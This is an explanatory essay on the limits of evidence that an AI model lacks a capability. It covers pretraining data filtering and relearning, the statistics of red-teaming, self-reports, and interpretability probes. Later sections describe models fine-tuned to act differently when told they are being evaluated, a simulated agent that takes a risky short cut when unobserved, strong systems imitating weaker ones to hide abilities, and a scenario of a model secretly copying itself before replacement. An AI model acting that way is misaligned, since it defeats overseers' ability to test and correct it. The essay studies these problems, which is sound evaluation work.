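A developer can also leave material out of the training data from the start. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on all of the training text and others on a version without documents about biology that might be misused. The strictest filter removed any document with at least two terms from a list, which was about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training.

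The researchers tested the models on a public set of harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so a model could appear to know biology when it was only good at multiple-choice tests. To prevent this, the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a second format, in which the model never sees the options together and the evaluator compares the probability it gives to each one. In that format the filtered models did no better than chance, and their general knowledge seemed unharmed.

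The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge. They report that the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. Retraining on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models, but it quickly undid a safeguard that the researchers had added to other models after pretraining. This contrast is the study's best evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge, because irrelevant text can restore a capability only if the model already had it.

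The filtered models lacked certain facts but could still use them when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. It was therefore true that a model did not know the answer, but the claim that the system could not answer the question would have been false once someone connected the model to a search engine.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical material from the training data token by token, since a harmless document may contain a few medical sentences. They note that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from snippets in a collection of English documents. Their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects. An unfiltered model could have learned to predict medical text equally well with about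 one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about one thirtieth.

### Does slow relearning show that the knowledge was absent?

Several researchers have proposed resistance to retraining as evidence that a model lacks a capability. Work from 2026 gives reasons to doubt this.

Part of the difficulty is practical, because retraining can restore performance lost through data filtering. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, read the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance* as the amount of retraining that restores the lost performance. They estimate that this would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues had said that 300 million tokens was not very much, and expected the text to be the harder thing to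 get. In Maiwald and colleagues' own models, which were trained on protein sequences, leaving out viral proteins worsened predictions of those proteins. Retraining on the missing families restored the performance, for about $80 of computing time in the largest model.

The speed of relearning also depends on things other than what the model knows. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the most medical documents from a body of text and trained language models on the rest. In one version, they regularly interrupted this training with steps that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They then retrained all the models on medical articles until each could predict unseen articles as well as an unfiltered model of its size. The table shows how many million tokens this took.

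| Treatment | 113 million parameters | 1,030 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Documents filtered | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Individual tokens filtered | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Documents filtered, then unlearning | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Documents filtered, with suppression during pretraining | 0.39 | 2.09 |

At the larger size, suppression multiplied the retraining needed by about 20. Ordinary training had withheld the same documents from the suppressed and filtered models, so the suppressed model may have relearned more slowly because suppression made medicine harder to learn, not because it knew far less. Glarou and Jaggi leave the explanation open. Even the slowest model caught up after retraining on about 0.01% as many tokens as it had seen in pretraining.

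These numbers are much smaller than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies used different models and different tests of recovery. One tested whether a model could predict medical prose as well as another model, and the other tested whether it could answer questions about biology.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) raises a more fundamental objection. A model's parameters can be changed without changing any of its outputs, and some of the resulting versions learn faster than others. When Rosati and colleagues changed the models from *Deep Ignorance* in this way, the filtered model learned about as well as the unfiltered one in the same number of steps. In another comparison, the unfiltered model learned more slowly. They conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance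 to tampering once one allows for such changes.

The experiments show that two models with the same behaviour and knowledge can relearn at different speeds, so speed is a poor measure of what a model knew beforehand. Similarly, someone who speaks Spanish may learn Portuguese quickly without having known any. The experiments do not suggest that the filtered models had hidden knowledge of the missing biology. They used fewer than 300 steps, so they also do not show what would happen over 10,000.

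The content of the retraining is more informative than its length. If a model recovers facts that were not in the retraining data and could not be worked out from it, it already had them. If the model was retrained on the subject being tested, a quick recovery is ambiguous unless the training was obviously too small to teach the skill, as with a single programming solution. Pretraining records help show that a model never learned something, although GPT-2's French shows how easily material can slip through.

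### What a model says about itself

Developers also train models to describe themselves in particular ways. A chatbot may say it has no feelings or goals because its developer rewarded that answer, or express affection for its users because its developer wanted a companion. A model that has only been pretrained may also claim feelings, since people with feelings wrote most of the text it learned from.

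The rule for weighing evidence shows why such statements settle so little. Let *F* be the hypothesis that a model has feelings and *D* its denial that it has any. Then

P(*F* | *D*) / P(not *F* | *D*) = [P(*D* | *F*) / P(*D* | not *F*)] × [P(*F*) / P(not *F*)]

The last fraction gives the odds before the denial, and the fraction before it measures how much the denial should change them. If training makes the model deny having feelings 99% of the time whether it has them or not, that fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same. The same applies to a companion that claims to be lonely. An answer that goes against the training is a little more interesting, but it could easily be a remnant of pretraining.

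The same goes for more ordinary capabilities. If a password-locked model had also learned to say "I am not good at mathematics", the statement would be no better evidence of its skill than its poor answers are.

Claims about goals are easier to check than claims about feelings. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, attribute goals to a system when doing so helps predict how it tends to behave. In this sense, a chess program has the goal of winning, although it never mentions one, and a language model that keeps finding new routes to the same result when blocked has a goal too, whatever it says. If a goal means a consciously felt desire, claims about goals are as difficult to check as claims about feelings.

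A model's account of its own conduct can be wrong even if nobody has trained it to give a particular answer. GPT-5, for instance, often misdescribed how it had distinguished human answers from machine ones. Researchers who use questionnaires to ask a model what it would do assume that it can predict its own behaviour and will report the prediction accurately. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young consider these strong assumptions. A self-report becomes useful when researchers can compare it with something they know independently, as they try to do in experiments on introspection.

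### Honesty and the ability to lie

People admire an honest woman partly because she could lie but doesn't. They don't give an accurate thermometer credit for honesty, because it can't lie.

If a model stays honest in hard cases, that is some reason to suspect that it could deceive. An estate agent selling a new house with a leaking roof might say, "No one has ever complained about the roof." This is true, because no one has lived there, but a buyer will probably take it to mean that the roof is sound. To avoid misleading remarks like this in many unfamiliar situations, an assistant has to work out what a reader will conclude from them, and deceiving someone takes much the same understanding.

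A few results from data filtering fit this idea. Some researchers removed toxic and harmful text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour. They suggested that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that this may hold for general tendencies, such as being abusive, but not for specialised knowledge, which could explain why the studies disagree. None of the studies tested lying.

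We also can't be sure that an honest AI is able to deceive. Recognising a misleading sentence is easier than inventing a convincing one, just as spotting a bad poem is easier than writing a good one. A system that only copied entries from an accurate encyclopedia would never lie, but it would also be unable to invent a lie.

Refusals are even less informative about what a model could do. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models could learn to refuse medical questions, and generalised this training to new cases better than unfiltered models did. So a model can refuse questions that it could not have answered anyway. The philosopher John Locke described a similar case. A man wakes in a room with someone he is glad to see, and chooses to stay and talk, unaware that the door is locked. He stays voluntarily, but he could not have left. An observer could not tell whether the door was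 locked by watching him talk, and would have to try it.

### Moral performance and moral competence

The same distinction applies to the claim that AI systems cannot tell right from wrong. Haas and colleagues argued in 2026 that evaluators should test moral competence as well as moral performance. A model performs well if its answers are morally acceptable, but it is competent only if it also gives those answers for the reasons that make them acceptable.

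Many existing tests of moral judgement are too easy to show competence. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young quote one that tells a model it is a babysitter and offers two actions: exposing the child to something potentially lethal, or keeping the child safe and entertained. A model could choose correctly by noticing which words sound nicer. A better test would vary the case, much as Harding and Sharadin vary the numbers in a sum. For example, a model judging someone who broke a promise to help a friend move house should change its judgement if the reason was an injured child rather than a party, but not if the friend had a different name. A model that responded correctly to such changes in many unfamiliar cases would have shown some competence, even if it reached its answers differently from people.

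A model could pass this test and still behave badly. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that answers to short written scenarios are a poor guide to what the same model will do as an agent, with tools and a long task. In their example of a questionnaire, a model is told that its developer will replace it tomorrow and asked whether it would secretly copy itself. A real agent might find the same news in an email, among lunch plans and a fire safety policy, and nobody would point out that it faced a moral choice. It would also have many more options than yes and no. They call their evidence for this gap preliminary, but the two situations clearly differ.

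This criticism concerns propensities. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that questionnaires may still measure something else, such as a model's ability to predict people's moral judgements, so the two positions are compatible. To find out whether an agent will keep its promises, we have to watch it at work, or at least in realistic trials, but we can learn more about whether it understands promises from carefully varied questions. A model that breaks a promise has not shown that it lacks moral competence, since a con artist breaks promises while understanding them very well.

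Alignment training makes the competence test harder to run. Developers may train a model to avoid taking sides on disputed moral questions, and it will then respond to a hard dilemma by listing the considerations without choosing. A marker who counted this as a failure would mistake trained reticence for an inability to judge. The marker could instead ask the model which of two answers most people would find more reasonable, or fine-tune it on a few decided cases and see whether it judges quite different ones sensibly.

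## What a finite number of tests can prove

Suppose a developer has dealt with every problem described so far, so that the test is fair and the model tries its best each time, but the model still never succeeds. How strongly this suggests that the model lacks the capability depends on what the developer can assume. The evidence is strongest when a cooperative model makes independent attempts at a random sample of the questions that matter. It is weaker if the questions are not a random sample, and weaker still if the model might not cooperate.

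### No successes in *n* attempts

Let *p* be the probability that the model succeeds on one attempt. The probability that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers usually reject any value of *p* that would make such a run of failures less than 5% likely. The largest value they cannot reject satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so the upper limit is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call it the rule of three, and doctors use it to estimate how common a side effect could be when it has not appeared in a trial.

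After 100 failures, the upper limit on the success rate is still 2.95%. Suppose a model succeeds at a task once in 1,000 attempts on average. The probability that it fails all 100 trials is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. Yet if people ask the released model to do the task 10,000 times, it will succeed about ten times. To lower the upper limit to one in 1,000, the tester needs 2,995 failures in a row.

The limit means that a model with a success rate above 3/*n* would fail all *n* tests less than one time in 20. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 3/*n*, because that probability also depends on how likely a higher rate was before the test.

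Testers who check many capabilities at once need a higher limit, because each capability adds another chance that a limit will be too low. For *M* capabilities with *n* attempts at each, a standard correction replaces 3/*n* with ln(*M*/0.05)/*n*. With 50 capabilities and 1,000 attempts at each, the limit rises from 0.3% to 0.69%. In *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026) show how to use the data to tighten this limit. They also prove that if the list of possibilities is endless, no limit fixed in advance is both useful and always valid. Testers can therefore set a limit more easily for named capabilities than for any they haven't thought of.

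*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning) evaluates claims that a capability is absent by testing whether a model's success rate is below a stated threshold. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied this test to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative findings were underpowered for the thresholds that the accompanying policy claims implied.

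Power is the probability that a test will support a true claim. Suppose the threshold is one success in 1,000 attempts and the model's real rate is one in 2,000. The claim that the model is below the threshold is true, but if the tester makes 2,995 attempts and allows no successes, the model will pass only 22% of the time. Making more attempts and allowing a few successes increases the power. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also give a procedure that lets testers stop as soon as the evidence is clear, which saves up to 40% of the attempts on average when the capability is absent.

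### How much a clean result should change anyone's mind

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model produce harmful output. AdvBench, a widely used set of prompts for this purpose, contains 520 harmful requests. Suppose a model gives no harmful answers to any of them, and the tester wants to know whether its rate of harmful answers is one in 1,000 or half that. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares how probable the clean result is under each hypothesis:

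(0.999 / 0.9995)⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.77

A tester who initially thought the two rates equally likely should now give the higher one a probability of 44% instead of 50%. If the two rates were instead 1% and 0.5%, the same clean result would give a ratio of 0.07 and reduce the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 7%. The 520 answers therefore provide good evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones.

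Both hypotheses here allow the model to produce harmful output sometimes. If the question is whether it can do so at all, the ratio depends on how well the test brings the capability out. Let *q*₁ be the probability that the test produces a success with a model that has the capability, and *q*₀ the probability that it appears to do so with a model that lacks it. After *n* independent runs without a success, the ratio is

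[(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀)]ⁿ

If *q*₁ is 0.9 and *q*₀ is 0.1, a single failed run gives a ratio of 1/9. Kaur calculates that a fixed list of questions would need about 4,400 clean answers to provide as much evidence about a rate of one in 1,000. A few runs of a test that nearly always exposes the capability therefore provide more evidence than thousands of questions that rarely expose it.

Developers can find *q*₁ by running the same test on a model that they know has the capability, such as a password-locked model. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the resulting rate. Without it, nobody can tell how much evidence a clean result provides. Testers can also overstate *n*. An expert who asks a hundred questions, choosing each based on the last answer, has completed only one run. A second run has to start again from the beginning.

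### Repeated attempts

A success rate of one in 1,000 sounds close to inability. But if the user can try again, the probability of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If a model succeeds on one attempt in 1,000 and the attempts are independent, it has a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts and a 95% chance in 3,000. When the task is to write a program that passes a set of automatic checks, software can keep asking the model until a program passes, and the combined system will nearly always succeed. A claim that an AI cannot write the program should therefore state how many attempts it had and whether there was a way to identify the successes. Retrying is much less useful for a bluff in a negotiation, because the other side remembers the bluffs that failed.

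A tester can't tell from an average success rate how much repeated attempts will help. A model that solves 0.1% of 1,000 problems may solve one problem every time and the other 999 never, or it may have a small chance of solving each. With repeated attempts, it would solve many more problems in the second case but no more in the first. The tester has to give the model the same problem many times to find out which case applies.

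*No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) did this with AI agents, looking for irreversible damage rather than success. Of 20 tasks, the smallest model caused damage on seven and the most capable model on one. An auditor who ran that one task once with the most capable model would have missed the damage 84% of the time. If runs are independent, the auditor would still miss it 25% of the time after eight runs, and would need 18 to bring this below 5%. An auditor who ran all 20 tasks once would probably have found no damage by the most capable model.

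Attempts also provide less evidence if they resemble each other. Test writers often produce many questions by rewording a few, and a model that fails one version will tend to fail the rest. The usual correction divides the number of questions by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of versions of each question and ρ measures how closely their results agree. If AdvBench's 520 requests came in groups of 25 and ρ were only 0.1, they would provide about as much evidence as 153 independent requests.

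### Showing that a machine is as good as people

A study that finds no significant difference between a machine and people has not shown that they are equal. Suppose that people solve 80 of 100 problems and a machine solves 72 of another 100 of the same kind. The gap of eight points is not statistically significant, but its 90% confidence interval runs from about two points in the machine's favour to 18 points in people's favour, so the machine could be about as good as people or much worse.

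Small studies can make two models look equal when they differ, so anyone who wanted to report "no significant difference" could use a short test. Kaur estimates that if one model gave harmful answers 0.5% of the time and another 1%, a test with AdvBench's 520 prompts would have only a 23% chance of detecting the difference. For an 80% chance, the tester would need about 3,700 prompts for each model.

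An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the person claiming parity. The researcher states in advance how large a difference would be too small to matter, say five percentage points. The researcher must then reject both the hypothesis that the machine is worse by five points or more and the hypothesis that it is better by five points or more. At the usual 5% level, this requires the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie between −5 and +5 points. In the example, the interval does not meet this requirement. Even if people and the machine both truly succeeded 80% of the time, the researcher would need to test each on about 1,100 problems to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence.

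Researchers set the margin by judging how large a difference matters, which depends on the claim. To show that a machine is at least as good as people, they need only the test that rules out its being worse. To show that its results match people's, they also need the test that rules out its being better.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends equivalence tests for studies of whether access to an AI makes people better at causing harm. Such studies often compare a few people who have the AI with a few who don't, then report no significant effect. Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to recruit enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm.

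### Questions nobody asked

All of these calculations assume that the test questions are a random sample of the ones that matter. If they aren't, no number of clean results is enough without some further assumption. In 1956, the mathematician Edward Moore proved a general version of this for machines that a tester can operate but not open. Each machine has a finite number of internal states, and an input moves it from one state to another and produces an output. Moore showed that for any such machine and any experiment on it, there is a different machine that would have given the same results. Some further experiment would tell the two apart, but a third machine would fit the results of both experiments.

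Imagine a sealed box with ten number keys and a light that comes on only after someone enters the right code. The box gives no sign that a code is partly right, and the tester can reset it after each attempt. The tester enters all 10,000 four-digit codes and the light stays off. The light may not work, or the code may have five digits. If the light also stayed off for every five-digit code, the code could still have six.

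The tester can settle the matter by finding an upper limit on the number of internal states the box has. Suppose the limit is five. If any sequence of keys turns on the light, the shortest such sequence never visits the same state twice, because the tester could shorten it by leaving out the key presses between the two visits. A route through five different states takes at most four key presses, so the failure of all 10,000 four-digit codes proves that the light will never come on.

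This proves from behaviour that a capability is absent, but the number of tests needed grows very quickly. A box with 13 states could have a 12-digit code, and trying every code at 1,000 a second would take about 32 years. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts. Knowing the model's size doesn't help much, since a five-state lock would take up almost none of its billions of parameters. Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models had locks of roughly this kind.

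A tester can estimate how a model will behave in ordinary use without ruling out every code. If the tester draws questions at random from real users' requests, the rule of three applies to those requests, however the model behaves on others. It doesn't apply to requests from a criminal who knows the password, or to users' requests if they change after the test.

However, most test questions do not come from real use. Kaur compared AdvBench and another set of harmful prompts with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. On a measure based on shared words, the test prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other and 0.057 to the real requests. Most of the real requests were probably harmless, so harmful prompts should look different from them. Kaur points out that the tests might still resemble real attacks, but knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

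A clean result on one kind of question supports a claim about another kind only if some assumption links the two. For example, suppose no type of request is more than ten times as common in real use as in the test. Then the failure rate in use is at most ten times the rate in the test, so 520 clean results limit the rate in use to 5.7% rather than 0.57%. If a type of request occurs in real use but never in the test, there is no such limit.

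### Behaviour that depends on being tested

The combination lock opens on one code, which ordinary users will hardly ever enter. A system that behaves differently whenever it isn't being tested would be much worse, because that covers nearly all of its use. A model has evaluation awareness if its behaviour depends on features that usually accompany tests. The term doesn't imply consciousness or a plan. A model might react to the tidy layout of test questions just as it reacts to a change of language.

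Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that when systems can do this, behavioural tests may be unable to identify which system the tester has. Let *H* be the set of all possible exchanges with a system, and *H*ₑ the finite part of it that the tests cover. Let θ and θ′ be two hypotheses about the system, and let π(*a* | *h*, *z*) be the probability of action *a* after exchange *h*, given a sign *z* that may reveal a test. Suppose that

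π_θ(*a* | *h*, *z*) = π_θ′(*a* | *h*, *z*) for every *h* in *H*ₑ and every *z* that occurs in testing,

but that the two differ somewhere outside *H*ₑ. Then for every set of results *D* that the tests could produce,

*P*_θ(*D*) = *P*_θ′(*D*)

No way of scoring the results can favour one hypothesis over the other. Santos-Grueiro's argument is about alignment, but it applies equally if θ is a system that cannot deceive and θ′ is one that deceives only outside tests.

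The proof is short because its assumptions almost contain the conclusion. Tests can't distinguish two systems that act identically in all of them. The main question is whether real systems like θ′ exist. Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a language model with 3 billion parameters to follow one policy when told in its instructions that it was being evaluated and another when not told this. The model did so without error on new prompts.

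A simulation in the same paper shows why a larger test of the same kind would not help. Agents had to cross a grid with deadly patches of lava. The bridge had guardrails in every test layout, but in only half the layouts in use. One agent always avoided the lava. The other avoided it when it detected guardrails and took a risky short cut when it didn't. In 100,000 test runs, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%, so the dangerous agent looked slightly safer. In use, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%. Santos-Grueiro designed the dangerous agent to behave this way, so the simulation illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

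Removing the guardrails from some test layouts would have exposed the difference at once. Santos-Grueiro also gives a limit on how much a system's behaviour can differ between testing and use. Suppose the two are equally likely, and let *I* be the mutual information between the signs available to the system and whether it is in a test. Then the probability of any type of action can differ by at most √(2*I*). If the best possible guess from those signs were right 55% of the time, *I* would be about 0.005 and the difference at most ten percentage points. Making tests look like real use is therefore worthwhile, but ten points is still far too much for an action that must never happen.

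### A minimum but never a maximum

Mahran reaches a similar conclusion by asking what the evaluator can perceive. His central concept is discrimination, meaning which inputs an agent can tell apart. Write *s* ≡_A *s*′ if inputs *s* and *s*′ look the same to evaluator *A*, and use ≡_B in the same way for the system *B* under test. *B* discriminates at least as finely as *A* if

*s* ≡_B *s*′ implies *s* ≡_A *s*′

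In other words, *B* can tell apart every pair of inputs that *A* can, and perhaps others. Mahran proves that such a system discriminates well enough to pass any test that *A* can grade, provided that every question has an acceptable answer. It can also give exactly the same answers as a system that discriminates no better than *A*. But if *B* can't tell apart two inputs that need different answers, it will give both the same answer and get at least one wrong.

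In Mahran's example, a judge marks solutions to problems but reads only the final number. One system reads both the reasoning and the number, while another reads only the number. If both reply with a valid solution that ends in the right number, the judge will never know that one can also recognise flawed reasoning. A judge who reads the reasoning would help if the more capable system cooperated. But if that system kept answering as though it had not read the reasoning, it would fail exactly where the weaker one fails.

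Passing a test therefore shows that *B* can make at least some distinctions, but it doesn't show the limit of what *B* can distinguish. Failing shows that *B* cannot tell some pair of inputs apart only if *B* is cooperative. To be cooperative in Mahran's sense, *B* must be willing, know which distinctions the evaluator makes, and choose its answers accordingly. A willing system that misunderstands the marking scheme can fail even if it can tell all the inputs apart.

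The result applies only indirectly to capabilities. A system that cannot tell two inputs apart cannot do a task that requires different answers to them, but a system that can tell them apart may still be unable to do the task. Mahran accepts that a model able to copy its prompt counts as distinguishing all prompts, whether or not it understands them. Most language models can copy short prompts, so their wrong answers usually show that they cannot do the task, not that they cannot tell the prompts apart. The theory's treatment of imitation is more useful for assessing claims that a capability is absent. If a system exactly reproduces the answers of a weaker one, no examination of its answers alone can reveal the difference, and Mahran concludes that a safety case based only on behaviour must assume that the system is cooperating.

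*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses a definition that seems to contradict this. It says that a capability evaluation produces an upper bound on how badly a model could score on some measure of risk. The developer finds this bound by eliciting the model's best performance on a similar task and extrapolating from it. But the bound covers only particular models in a particular setting, and it holds only if the developer really has elicited their best performance and extrapolated correctly. Mahran says that a tester cannot avoid assumptions of this kind.

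### What the two proofs assume

Both papers are preprints, and neither proves that testing is useless. The table gives their main assumptions and what happens without them.

| Preprint | Assumption | What weakens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Santos-Grueiro | Testers see only some of the possible exchanges | If they could test every exchange, as with a small enough lock, no hidden difference could remain |
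| Santos-Grueiro | The system can react to signs of testing | Behaviour could still differ on untested inputs, but random samples of real use would again limit how often |
| Santos-Grueiro | At least two possible systems agree in tests and differ elsewhere | If a limit on size or design rules out all but one, the tests identify it |
| Santos-Grueiro | Testers see only behaviour | Evidence from inside the system might separate the hypotheses |
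| Mahran | Each answer depends only on the current input, and any randomness counts as part of it | A system with memory falls outside the proof, and one with uncontrolled randomness can pass by luck |
| Mahran | An agent either tells two inputs apart or does not | With partial discrimination, failures become less certain and the minimum less exact |
| Mahran | The evaluator tries every relevant input | A pass no longer guarantees the minimum, because the evaluator may have missed the inputs that the system confuses |
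| Mahran | A system that hides an ability can work out and give the weaker system's answers | Its mistakes may reveal that it is not the weaker system, though not that it is hiding something |
| Mahran | The system stays the same during testing | Further training may expose an ability that its answers concealed |

An evaluator can mostly rule out luck by repeating the questions. Mahran calculates that a system that cannot tell two inputs apart and answers at random has at most a one in four chance of passing on both. If the evaluator tries each input five times, the chance of passing every time is below one in 1,000.

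The assumption about imitation matters more. Mahran proves that a suitable set of answers exists, but not that a real system could work them out. To imitate a weaker chess player, for example, a strong player would have to predict which mistakes that player would make. A tester who asked enough questions might notice mistakes that no weak player makes, but would still need to know how genuinely weak players play.

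### What is possible and what is likely

A finite number of tests cannot prove that an AI lacks a capability, because the AI might show it on an untested input or hide it during testing. But two hypotheses that predict the same test results are not necessarily equally likely. Tests also cannot rule out that a pocket calculator has a hidden ability to write poetry, yet people are confident that it doesn't, because they know how calculators are made and nothing in that process would give one this ability.

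Knowing how a developer trained a model can similarly support a claim that it lacks a capability. O'Brien and colleagues' models, for example, had never seen the biology documents filtered out of their training data, so ignorance explains their wrong answers better than perfect concealment does. Training may also favour simple rules over rules with a special exception for tests. Santos-Grueiro replies that about 1,500 examples were enough to produce such an exception. Because those examples were designed for that purpose, the experiment shows that ordinary training methods can produce an exception, but not how often one would arise by accident.

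For other capabilities, the same kind of knowledge gives more reason to suspect a hidden ability. Language models learn from an enormous amount of text in which people lie, bluff and flatter, and developers then reward them for being honest in situations that resemble tests. This makes a hidden ability to deceive much more plausible in a language model than a hidden ability to write poetry is in a calculator. Finding no deception in tests is therefore weaker evidence that the model can't deceive.

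Under Kaur's rule for deciding when to release a model, the number of tests required can depend heavily on the developer's starting odds that the model is unsafe. Suppose releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. If the developer starts with even odds, clean results must reduce those odds by a factor of 100. This takes 9,204 clean results if an unsafe model has a harm rate of one in 1,000 and a safe model has half that rate. With starting odds of one to 20, it takes 3,217, and at one to 100 or lower, the rule requires no tests. A developer who can choose the starting odds privately can therefore make almost any amount of testing look sufficient.

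The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) accepts that capability tests can support a good safety argument for systems that are weak enough, as long as the developer explains why the tests were adequate. It says confidence in such an argument should fall as test results approach the level at which a system would need stronger safeguards. A system that has nearly succeeded needs only a slightly better prompt or a few more attempts to succeed, and its near misses are evidence that it learned most of the task in training.

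## Evidence from a system's design and internal workings

The proofs by Santos-Grueiro and Mahran apply to testers who see only behaviour. Millière, in *The Turing Tests of today are mistaken*, argues that behaviour strictly limits what anyone can infer about a machine's intelligence, and that researchers should study the mechanisms behind it. An evaluator can find evidence of these mechanisms in a system's design or in the numbers it computes as it runs.

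### What a model cannot remember

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that her dog is called Biscuit, ends the session, opens a new one and asks for the dog's name. The software works out the probability of each possible answer from only two things, the model's parameters and the text of the current session:

P(answer | parameters, current text)

The developer doesn't change the parameters between sessions, and the new text doesn't mention Biscuit, so the probabilities are the same as if the first session had never happened. This is enough to show, without a test, that the model cannot remember the name. A test could even mislead, because a model that guessed popular dog names would sometimes be right.

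Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, list the lack of a lasting memory for events among the main differences between the language model Claude and a human mind. That is correct for the model alone, but many chatbots now have a memory tool, a program that lets the model save notes to a file and adds them to the text of later sessions. The model can write down the name of the user's dog in one session and read it in the next. Its parameters still hold no trace of the earlier session, but the chatbot can tell the user things she said yesterday.

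Mahran points out that if the claim is about the deployed system, adding a tool to that system creates a different one. If a developer proves that a model alone lacks a capability and then sells the model with a memory tool, the proof does not apply to the product.

Whether reading a note counts as remembering is an older question. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a man with Alzheimer's disease who relies on a notebook keeps some of his beliefs in it. For most practical purposes, the chatbot's notes can serve as memory too. But they hold only what the model wrote down, and GPT-6 Astra scored much lower on ARC-AGI-3 when it kept only notes, which suggests that much can be lost. A model with fixed parameters and a file of notes can carry forward only what fits in text, whereas a violinist keeps something from her practice that she couldn't write down.

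### Five cups and a fixed number of layers

A system's design can also limit what it can work out. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens in parallel, using the results of the layer below. A longer prompt therefore increases the work done within each layer, but not the number of steps the model can carry out in sequence.

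Suppose a model is given a row of five cups and a list of rearrangements, such as "swap the first and the fourth", and must state the final order without writing any working first. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer of fixed depth can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, if the precision of its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. TC⁰ contains the problems that reasonably small circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers of simple voting gates. The cup problem is among the hardest in another class, NC¹, whose circuits may get deeper as the input gets longer. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NC¹ lie outside TC⁰. If they are right, no such transformer can solve the cup problem for lists of every length, however its developer trains it.

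The theorem covers every possible setting of the parameters, which no amount of testing could do. But it doesn't show that any particular model must fail on any particular list. A model with enough layers might be able to merge neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, halving the list each round, so that ten rounds would deal with a list of 1,000.

Writing out the working removes the limit. If the model writes the current order of the cups after every rearrangement, each step needs only the previous order and the next rearrangement, and a list of 1,000 rearrangements gets 1,000 steps. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a slightly generalised transformer can solve problems of this kind if the number of written steps can grow in proportion to the input's length. So a model that cannot track the cups when it must answer at once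 may be able to track them when it can write first.

The second proof shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them. The reasoning models were allowed to write out their steps in the Tower of Hanoi and still went wrong at around eight disks.

### Looking for a representation

Developers choose a model's design but not what its billions of parameters encode. Interpretability is the study of these internal workings. Researchers record the model's activations, the numbers each layer computes as the model processes a text, and try to find out what these numbers represent.

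A probe is a simple program that learns to read one piece of information from the activations. To find out whether a model registers that a sentence is false, a researcher could record its activations for a thousand true sentences and a thousand false ones, train a probe on most of them and test it on the rest. If the probe does well, the activations must differ between the two groups. In Mahran's notation, let φ(*s*) be the model's activations for input *s*, and *p*(φ(*s*)) the probe's reading of them. Then

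if *p*(φ(*s*)) ≠ *p*(φ(*s*′)), then φ(*s*) ≠ φ(*s*′)

Identical probe readings don't prove that the activations are the same, because the probe may discard the difference between them. Mahran concludes that a probe can establish absence only if it preserves all the information in the activations it reads. A researcher could meet this condition by comparing the complete activations. But two different prompts nearly always produce somewhat different activations, if only because their wording differs, so the comparison would hardly ever show that anything was missing.

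A probe's success also needs checking, because the false sentences may have contained rarer words, or the model may carry the information without using it. Researchers can rule this out by changing the activations and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper Anthropic published in July, used a tool called the Jacobian lens to do both. For each layer, they measured how a small change in its activations *h* would change the model's final activations, and averaged this over 1,000 prompts:

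*J* = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*

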